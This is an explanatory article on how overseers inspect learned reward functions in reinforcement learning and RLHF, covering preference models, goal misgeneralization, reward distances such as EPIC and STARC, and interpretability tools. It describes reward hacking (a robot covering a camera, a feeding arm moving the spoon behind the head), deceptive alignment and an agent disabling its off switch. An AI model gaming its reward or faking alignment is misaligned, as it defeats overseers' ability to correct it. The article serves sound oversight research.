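# Reading an AI agent's objective: how overseers inspect learned reward functions and use what they find

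## The overseer, the agent and the learned reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it until the scores go up. The program is called an *agent*, and its surroundings may be a video game, a simulated workshop or a conversation with a user. At every step, the surroundings are in some *state*. The agent receives an observation of that state, often a partial one, and picks an *action*. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use as a test bed, the observation is the picture on the screen, the actions are runs and jumps, and the reward is 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else.

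Training aims at the sum of rewards over a whole run, and it usually counts later rewards for less. The sum is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a coin 20 steps away contributes about 8.2 to the return and a coin 50 steps away about 6.1, so the shorter route gives the higher return.

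The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. In modern systems it is almost always a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to increase the average return. The *overseer* is the person or system responsible for the agent, who watches it and can stop, retrain or change it. Because nobody writes the policy by hand, the overseer can't look up what the agent will try to bring about.

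### Learning a reward from people

CoinRun's reward fits in one line of code, but most tasks are harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula over those readings often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. So developers fit a function, called a *learned reward*, to evidence from people and train the agent on it.

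Some of the evidence comes from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of a person doing a task and searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been the best available. The recordings never single out one function, because a function that gives zero to everything makes any behaviour optimal, and many less trivial functions fit the same data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a learner that watches people drive. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the learner comes to reward braking while the indicator is on. This reward fits every recording but has nothing to do with why people brake. Demonstrations also need someone who can do the task, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

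Comparisons are easier to give. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to judge. To turn the choices into a reward function they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The model takes the probability that the person prefers A to B to be

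P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Suppose the reward network gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person picks A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If she picks A, the training loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

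Only the difference between two totals matters, so 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. The absolute level of a learned reward carries no information, and an overseer learns nothing from a single score without another to compare it with. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without that allowance, a gap of 10 points would mean that people choose the option with the lower total only about once in 22,000 times, and people make mistakes more often than that even when the answer is obvious.

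The formula also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, assigning one score to each option cannot reproduce their choices. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this as a reason for methods that drop the single score and treat preference learning as a game between policies.

### Training a policy on the learned reward

The learned reward replaces the game's score, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the agent on it. In the 2017 experiments, three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and improved against the current reward estimate, a person compared pairs of clips, and the reward network updated on the answers. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip, for which there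 was no obvious reward formula.

Developers of chatbots use the same recipe under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and fit a *reward model* to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The language model is now the policy, π, and training maximizes the average of

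r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for possible responses have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Lambert explains that the penalty is needed because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that optimizes it too hard gets high scores while giving poor answers. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's first, general stage. Developers also use rewards they can verify, for instance by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct.

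*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies one source of the trouble: developers fit the reward function to predict comparisons, then use it to train an agent. A function can get nearly every comparison right and still give a very high score to an odd response that no person ever saw. Because training searches for high scores, it can lead the agent to produce that response.

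### Intended reward, learned reward, internal objective

An overseer has to distinguish three things. The *intended reward* scores outcomes the way the people training the agent want. The *learned reward* is the function they actually fit. The *internal objective* is the criterion the trained agent uses to choose its actions.

Suppose a household robot clears up after meals. The intended reward is for putting clean dishes back in the cupboard, which is what its owners want. The people who supplied the comparisons saw only photographs of the worktop, so the learned reward is high when the worktop is empty. All the crockery in the training kitchens was white, and the robot's policy learned to choose actions that remove white objects from the worktop. As long as the robot works in those kitchens and washes what it clears, nobody can tell these three objectives apart by watching it. If it hid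 dirty plates in a drawer, the learned reward would be high but the owners would be unhappy. In a house with blue plates, the robot leaves the plates on the worktop and removes a pile of white napkins, which disappoints the owners and also scores badly on the learned reward. An overseer who understood the learned reward perfectly would have wrongly predicted an empty worktop in that house.

The robot's fixation on white objects is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although training rewarded the right behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it in CoinRun by training agents on levels where the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they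 generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but running right had earned the same 10 points in every training level, and it seems to be easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. However, developers can only use this fix if they know which feature to vary, and they might not have thought to vary the colour of the crockery.

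Goal misgeneralization differs from plain failure because the agent still acts competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert partner. When its visual input was turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although its observations included the penalties. It usually scored worse than if it had done nothing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that giving a planning agent a better model of the world may just make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal if its way of scoring outcomes is biased.

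Both definitions of goal misgeneralization concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the tall wall" as a description of their agent's behaviour. The claim that an agent has an internal objective is stronger, because it concerns the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

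### What the overseer must find out, and when

In *High-level interpretability*, the alignment researcher Paul Colognese (2023) proposes looking for that mechanism directly, and his model of oversight explains why. The model has an agent that reliably selects actions that steer the world towards some *target outcome*. The overseer knows the agent's architecture, sees what the agent observes and does, and can inspect its weights and activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). It can shut the agent down, train it further, or feed what it finds into the training signal. The overseer also has its own preferences about how the world should end up. To act on them, it must identify the agent's target and then judge whether that target is acceptable, which it may fail to do even if it has identified the target correctly.

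The overseer must do both before the agent brings about the outcome. After that, stopping the agent may undo nothing, and if the outcome includes a disabled off switch, the overseer can't stop it. Behaviour is a poor source of early warning. The CoinRun agents looked flawless until the coin moved. Colognese is also concerned with deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well during training because good behaviour serves some other objective later. Watching such an agent would reassure the overseer until the agent stopped behaving well.

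He looks inside the agent because, he argues, the evidence must be there. An agent that reaches its target from many different starting points must each time choose actions that lead to the target over actions that don't. To make that choice, it needs some information about the target. It must have this information before it reaches the target, because it uses the information to get there.

Colognese defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to the target outcome. A simple example is a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches on a radiator or an air conditioner. Suppose two thermostats are in a room at 20 °C, one set to 18 °C and the other to 22 °C. Both get the same reading, but one cools and the other heats, so the difference must be inside the devices. Each stores its target temperature as a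 constant, which anyone who can read the program can find. In a chess engine, the internal objective is the evaluation function that directs the search for good moves.

The argument establishes that the information exists, but not where it is or what it looks like. Colognese expects it to be extremely hard to detect and interpret in an arbitrary neural network. His theory cannot yet separate the objective from the other information the agent uses to choose actions. An agent in a maze, for example, needs the position of the walls as much as the position of its target. He expects information about the current situation, such as where the target is now, to be easier to find than information that stays the same across situations. For agents with an internal function that assigns values to states of the world, his *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* suggests searching for the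 states with the highest values, which would also require advanced interpretability tools. Target information may not resemble the target, either. In the CoinRun agents, it may be little more than a strong bias towards the right-hand side of the screen, and the overseer would still have to work out where that bias leads.

### Why an objective might be easier to read than behaviour

Some researchers still expect the objective to be the more intelligible part of a capable agent. Their favourite illustration comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who in *Belief in Intelligence* imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He has no idea whether the friend will turn left or right at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend's house were on the other side of town. A reader of the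 essay replied that thermostats are the same, since someone who knows the dial is set to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but can hardly ever predict when the heating will come on.

Michaud and colleagues use the example of a drive to the airport to argue for inspecting reward functions as well as policies. The goal "get to the airport" is easier to understand than a method for getting there through any possible traffic. They grant that human objectives are too complicated to write down by hand. But they expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly, while agents' policies could quickly become more complex, so the advantage of reading the reward should increase over time. They also note that when a trained agent fails, an overseer often can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the learned reward was wrong or the agent wasn't trained well enough on it. Inspecting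 the reward function can settle that, and an overseer can do it before any policy exists.

Yudkowsky says his prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. Without that competence, the car may end up anywhere. Another reader objected that a pinball also ends up in a predictable hole, with no intelligence involved. But a driver, unlike a pinball, finds another way to the same destination when someone blocks the usual path. So knowing an agent's objective lets someone predict the outcome only if the agent adjusts its actions to reach that outcome, and only in places where it is good at doing so. Even then, they can't predict what happens along the way, such as how many red lights the friend will run.

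Applying the airport argument to learned rewards requires two further assumptions, both shakier. The first is that the agent wants what its training encouraged. The passenger in the story knows what the driver wants, but an overseer who reads a learned reward knows only what training encouraged, and in goal misgeneralization the agent pursues something else. The second is that the learned reward is as simple as the objective it stands for. "Reach the airport" is a short description in English, but a learned reward is a neural network, and in chatbot training it is built from a language model. Michaud and colleagues themselves found that networks trained on very simple rewards had often picked up surprising rules. The airport argument is a reason to start with the reward function, but it doesn't make the function easy to read.

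The overseer first works out which outcome the learned reward favours and inspects the reward function or reward model for faults. It then looks inside the trained agent for its objective, which may differ from the outcome the reward favours. It uses this evidence to decide whether to intervene and, if so, must correct whatever is wrong in the reward or the agent.

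## Predicting the outcome from the reward function

An overseer can read a reward function to learn which situations score highly. To predict what the agent will do, the overseer also needs to know how the environment responds to actions, how steeply the agent discounts later rewards, and how well it optimizes.

### One reward, two outcomes

Here is an invented example. A cleaning robot works in a room with a camera on a low shelf. It earns 1 for every step at which the camera shows no mess and 0 for every other step, and its discount factor is 0.9. Its owner wants a clean room. The robot can drape a cloth over the camera, which starts to pay at step 1, or clean the room, which starts to pay at step 3. Either way the reward then continues forever. Counting steps from 0, the two returns are

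cover: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

clean: 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29

A robot that maximizes its return covers the camera. The two plans give the same rewards from step 3 onwards, so the entire 1.71 difference in return comes from steps 1 and 2. Suppose the developers add a one-off penalty p for covering the camera, applied at step 1. This lowers the return from covering by 0.9p, so cleaning has the higher return when 0.9p is more than 1.71, or when p is more than 1.9.

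That threshold is 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough when γ = 0.5. If the developers set the penalty to 1.8, a robot with γ = 0.5 cleans the room and a robot with γ = 0.9 covers the camera, although both have the same reward function.

If the owner moves the camera to the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, cleaning still returns 7.29 and nothing else returns more, so the same reward favours what the owner wants. An owner who tested the robot only in rooms with ceiling cameras would see a clean room every time. Clumsiness can also make cleaning the better choice. If the robot gets the cloth onto the shelf camera only 80% of the time, and a failed attempt jams its arm for good, covering is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 on average, slightly less than cleaning.

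The outcome also depends on the training process, because a robot that learns by trial and error can only learn from what it has tried. If the cloth never lands on the camera during training, the robot will probably settle on cleaning, even though covering the camera has the higher return. A better optimizer would find the covering strategy, so improving the optimizer can make the outcome worse.

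*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the same problem. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A while A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

### Different numbers, same policy

Suppose the developers try to fix the cleaning robot with a bonus. They give it a reward of 4.5 at the step when the room becomes clean, and then 0.5 instead of 1 for each step that it stays clean. The reward for covering the camera is still 1 per step. The return from cleaning is now 0.9² × 4.5 + 0.5 × 7.29 = 3.645 + 3.645 = 7.29, the same as before the change, so the robot still covers the camera.

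The bonus is an example of *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 5 when the room is clean and 0 otherwise. Entering the clean state adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and staying there adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Leaving it subtracts 5, so the robot can't gain reward by making a mess and cleaning it up again. Over a whole run, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. As Jenner and Gleave (2022) explain in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, the policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

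If the developers had given the bonus and also kept the full reward of 1 per step, cleaning would have returned 7.29 + 3.645 = 10.935, more than covering. The two versions differ only by half a point of upkeep reward per step, but that is enough to change which action returns more.

Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies however the environment behaves and wherever the agent starts. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policies, and that any other kind of added term changes them for some reward in some environment.

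This result concerns the best policies, and a real agent may not find one. Jenner and Gleave, who use shaping to simplify a reward before plotting it, warn that shaping can make training easier or harder, so an agent may learn different behaviour from two equivalent rewards. In the example, a robot that happens to earn the 4.5 early in training might keep cleaning and never discover the cloth.

### What behaviour and choices leave open

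Many reward functions favour the same policy, so data from people may not be enough to identify which reward function is the right one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains undetermined even if the developers have unlimited data and the right model of how people produce it.

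Demonstrations by a perfect expert reveal only which actions are best, so every reward with the same best actions in that environment fits equally well. In a room with a ceiling camera, a person who cleans diligently could be maximizing "no mess in the room" or "no mess on camera". An expert's mistakes can reveal more. If she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and how the frequency depends on the seriousness is known, the frequencies show how much worse one action is than another. The demonstrations then determine the reward up to potential shaping and a change that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several states, S′-redistribution moves reward from one of them to another while keeping the action's average reward the same. It also allows any reward for a transition that can't happen.

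Noise also helps when people compare clips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a person picks clip A over clip B 73% of the time, A's total reward is 1 point higher. Unlimited noisy comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every possible transition. If people compare only complete runs from the start, some shaping remains undetermined. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the clips, which may not be enough to choose the best action when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if we know only that covering the camera beats cleaning and cleaning beats doing nothing, we can't tell what the clumsy robot should do. It should clean if the values are 9, 7.29 and 0, but try to cover the camera if they are 9, 1 and 0.

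Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In practice, people's mistakes don't follow a formula, and datasets are finite.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for an agent that stays in the environment where it was trained, because the remaining candidates share the same optimal policies. But Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose consequences differ in a new environment, a reward can fit a wide range of training data perfectly and still give that action any average value there. When the camera is on the ceiling, the robot's arm can't reach it, so the transition to "camera covered" never occurs and the data don't constrain its reward. That reward matters once the owner moves the camera to a shelf, where the arm can reach it.

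The proof assumes that the reward depends on the state an action leads to. It covers only what the data can guarantee, so a particular learning algorithm might still happen to make a sensible choice where the data leaves the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, which for the robot would mean including some rooms where the camera is within reach.

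### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If an overseer had the intended reward written down, it could compare the learned reward with it. Shaping and rescaling change a reward's numbers without changing the best policy, so simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work. Developers usually train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the intended one. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that a bad result may come from the training rather than the learned reward, and that a good result applies only to the test environment.

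Their alternative, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), needs no policy. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state s and adds the discounted average for leaving the next state s′. Those averages include any potential attached to either state, so the potential cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a collection of transitions and defines the distance between them as √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

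Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, the best route to the goal is the same under both. If the floor is slippery, the best route under one of them is a detour that loses 1 point, because a slip on the direct route could lose 4. Watching trained agents on the dry floor would suggest that the rewards are the same, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

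They also proved that a small distance limits *regret*, which is how much intended reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. The regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, D is the EPIC distance, and K is large if the policy visits transitions that are rare in the collection used to compute D. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 limits the regret only to 16 times K times the size of the reward.

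In practice the distance predicted performance better than the bound suggests. In a simulated maze, a reward fitted to preference comparisons was 0.069 from the true one, and agents trained on it averaged a return of −5.57, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and agents trained on them averaged −27.3 and −30.7. The ranking of good and bad rewards also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

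Gleave and colleagues then built a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. On transitions from random wandering, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. On an expert's transitions, the distance was 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour that went round the wall and then strayed.

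Another weakness of EPIC is that it draws states independently, so many of the resulting transitions are physically impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function is likely to assign an arbitrary reward to a home robot teleporting across a room, since nothing like it occurs in the training data. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly follow. In two simulated tasks, one in navigation and one with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did. However, it needs such a model, and its comparison doesn't cover environments that behave very differently from the one modeled.

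DARD came without a bound on regret, and it can still count impossible transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment with three states in a fixed loop and two rewards that are both zero on every move the agent can make. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but DARD measures a difference between them because they differ on impossible moves. The paper also criticizes EPIC's bound for comparing regret with the size of the reward function. For example, if a robot gets 100 points on sunny days and can affect its return by only 2, losing those 2 points is the worst it can do, but the loss looks minor compared with 100.

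Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping before it compares the rewards. One way to do this takes any fixed policy π and its value function V, the expected return from each state under π, and computes

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a next state that can actually follow. Dividing by a measure of size removes the scale. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees low worst-case regret relative to the range of returns available, and a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. EPIC provides no guarantee of the latter kind. Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance could provide one for every environment at once, since in some environments actions make no difference.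 STARC avoids this obstacle by fixing the environment in advance.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Larger environments require sampling, which adds error. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, which should be 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.7, so the ranking was still correct.

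All three methods need a reference reward, but an overseer who already had the intended reward would have little reason to learn one. Gleave and colleagues propose collecting learned rewards from different methods and datasets and trusting the largest group that agrees. Jenner and Gleave reply that such comparisons can't establish that any of the rewards is correct. If all the evidence comes from photographs of the worktop, every method may learn that an empty worktop is good, and the largest group would then share that mistake.

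### Accurate on the data, wrong for the agent

When developers have no reference reward, they usually hold back some of the comparisons from training and check how many the learned reward predicts correctly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that a good result holds only for data like the test data, and that optimizing the reward moves the agent away from such data.

The cleaning robot shows how a learned reward with a small average error can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the reward is learned from 10,000 recorded steps, and in one of them a cloth happens to cover the camera. The learned reward gives that step 1 point where the owner would give 0, and it is exactly right on all the others, so its average error is 0.0001. But the trained robot covers the camera and leaves it covered, so the learned reward is wrong on every step from step 1 onwards. By the owner's standard, the robot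 earns 0 instead of 7.29.

An average error weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the data, while the agent's losses depend on how often its policy runs into the mistake. In this example, the policy runs into the mistake 10,000 times as often as it occurs in the data, so K in the EPIC bound would have to be at least 10,000. The developers could rule out a mistake of this size by requiring an average error below 0.0001, but rarer steps would require a lower threshold. If no recorded step shows a covered camera, the reward function could still be wrong about covered cameras even with an average error of zero.

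The same thing happens with rewards that nobody designed to fail. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, fitted a reward network to them, and trained agents on the learned reward.

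| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the agents doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 points on that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 124 on it, so training had optimized the learned reward effectively.

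In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The two shrank together in most of the recorded attempts, because the spoon approached from in front of the face. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the network had learned a slight correlation between high reward and fast-moving joints, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

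Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the reward model relies on features that correlate with success in the data but don't cause it. The reward here is wrong, so an agent that follows it faithfully will fail. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agents pursued something else.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did little for feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. Leaving out a relevant input was worse. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent that could not observe the food could still learn to feed the person when it trained on the true reward.

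Test accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the trained agents performed. Some reward models that scored 99.5% on validation comparisons produced worse agents than models that were trained on less data and scored 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured EPIC distance, and the results reversed depending on which data they used. Rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect answers on the comparison data, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited.

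### Optimizing a flawed reward harder

Chatbot developers call this problem *over-optimization*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, uses experiments by Gao and colleagues to describe a common way to measure it. They optimized responses against one reward model and also scored them with a second model that wasn't used in the optimization. The gap between the two scores shows how far the responses exploit peculiarities of the first model. The second model is a practical substitute for the missing intended reward, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that both models share.

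One of the two optimization methods in those experiments was best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. It needs no further training, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each response has a 0.1% chance of containing an odd feature that the reward model overrates so much that any response with it outscores every response without it. Raising N from 1 to 1,000, with the same reward model, raises the chance that the system returns a response with that feature from 0.1% to about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

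*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on the regret of best-of-N that grows with the reward model's largest error, which a test of average accuracy may miss. It also studies a softer rule that picks one of the N responses at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. The softer rule has a tighter regret bound when the reward model is over-optimized, and it helped in the experiments when the reward model was poor.

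So an overseer who can't make the reward more accurate may still get a better outcome by optimizing it less. But limiting the optimization can be difficult. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the states in the comparison data, using a second network to estimate how far the agent had strayed. Performance got worse because the agent exploited the penalty too.

Overseers can instead collect people's judgements of the behaviour that optimizing the reward produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from an imperfect reward and corrects it with preferences, using a reference policy alongside a policy optimized for the current version of the reward. Its bounds on total regret match those of earlier preference-learning methods up to constant factors. These bounds assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and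 that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. If those features leave out something people care about, like the food in the feeding task, the bounds no longer apply.

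## Inspecting a reward network in a small environment

Tien and colleagues knew that their feeding reward was wrong because they could compare it with the true reward. An overseer usually has only the learned network, and can't tell what it rewards by reading its weights. In a small environment, such as a grid of squares or an old video game, the overseer can still map which parts of the input affect the reward, guess what rule would produce that map, and test the guess on inputs designed to check it. If the rule is wrong, the overseer then checks whether the error changes what a trained agent does.

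Michaud and colleagues followed these steps in 2020, in what they believed was the first use of neural-network interpretability methods on reward functions. They made the learning problem unusually easy by fitting each network directly to the environment's true reward rather than to human judgements, using transitions recorded from an expert agent. Human error therefore can't explain the odd rules they found. Later studies, up to 2024, simplified rewards before plotting them, generated test cases automatically, and replaced the network with a decision tree.

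### Mapping what the reward responds to

A gradient saliency map shows how much the predicted reward would change if each input changed slightly. For a given transition, a program computes the derivative of the reward with respect to every input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and displays the sizes of the derivatives as an image.

The map shows only the effects of small changes, so it can miss an important input. Suppose the reward depends on the brightness x of one pixel, from 0 to 1, through the formula 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))). At x = 1 the derivative is only 0.07, so the pixel looks unimportant, even though turning it off would lower the reward from 0.99 to 0.01. At x = 0.5 the derivative is 2.5, so the map highlights the same pixel.

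An occlusion map uses larger changes to the image. The program blurs one region at a time and makes a heat map of how much each blur changes the predicted reward. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is and, if the input contains several video frames, how it is moving. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for a gridworld, where single pixels matter, and blurring for Atari games, where the relevant objects cover blocks of pixels. They tried several other standard methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

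Both kinds of map show where the reward is sensitive, but not what rule the network applies there. To test a possible rule, Michaud and colleagues built counterfactual inputs by hand, including situations that would never occur in the environment. These inputs take longer to make than a map, but they can show that a proposed rule is wrong.

### A reward for seeing no goal

In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network receives two 11 × 11 greyscale pictures, one from before each move and one from after. An agent standing on the block hides it, so computing the reward correctly requires locating the block in the earlier picture and checking whether the agent covers that square in the later one.

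The saliency maps didn't fit this rule. The gradients were far larger for the later picture than for the earlier one, although the later picture alone doesn't show where a hidden block was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere after the move and 1 if none is. In the training environment the two rules always agree, because the block disappears only when the agent covers it. The researchers edited the pictures to test which rule the network used.

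| Edited transition | Correct reward | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | about 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | large negative number |

The last result was a large negative number, which a simple switch between 0 and 1 would never give. Michaud and colleagues therefore refined the guess and concluded that the network penalizes visible goal blocks.

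They then built an environment with a goal block in both corners and trained agents there using the old reward network. Its outputs were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. But the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. An agent on a goal covers one of the two blocks, so fewer blocks are visible and the network still gives a higher reward than when the agent is away from the goals.

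Michaud and colleagues also imagined an environment where the same fault would be disastrous. It contains an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. The learned reward is about 1 when no goal block is visible, so it would encourage the agent to go to this object, and the agent would receive no true reward. They didn't build this environment, but the test without a goal block supports the prediction.

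Saliency maps give equal weight to every change in output, so they can't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. Rescaling a reward changes every output but leaves the best policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may barely change the outputs but send the agent somewhere else. Michaud and colleagues therefore call their methods conservative, meaning that the methods flag many differences that don't affect behaviour. They also warn that the methods may miss faults, so an overseer can't treat a clean result as proof that the reward is sound.

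### Breakout and Seaquest

The same researchers trained reward networks for two Atari games on stacks of four video frames, with a reward of 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps usually highlighted the ball. This makes sense, because the player can't be about to score when the ball is far from the bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the maps highlighted the score display.

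The difference comes from when each game updates its score display. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without reading them. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late to help predict the reward. Michaud and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the score, which made the Seaquest network's predictions much noisier but left the Breakout network's unchanged.

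The researchers then trained agents on the true and the learned rewards, both with the score shown and with it hidden, and measured the agents' returns on the true reward.

| Game | Return when trained on true reward | Return when trained on learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
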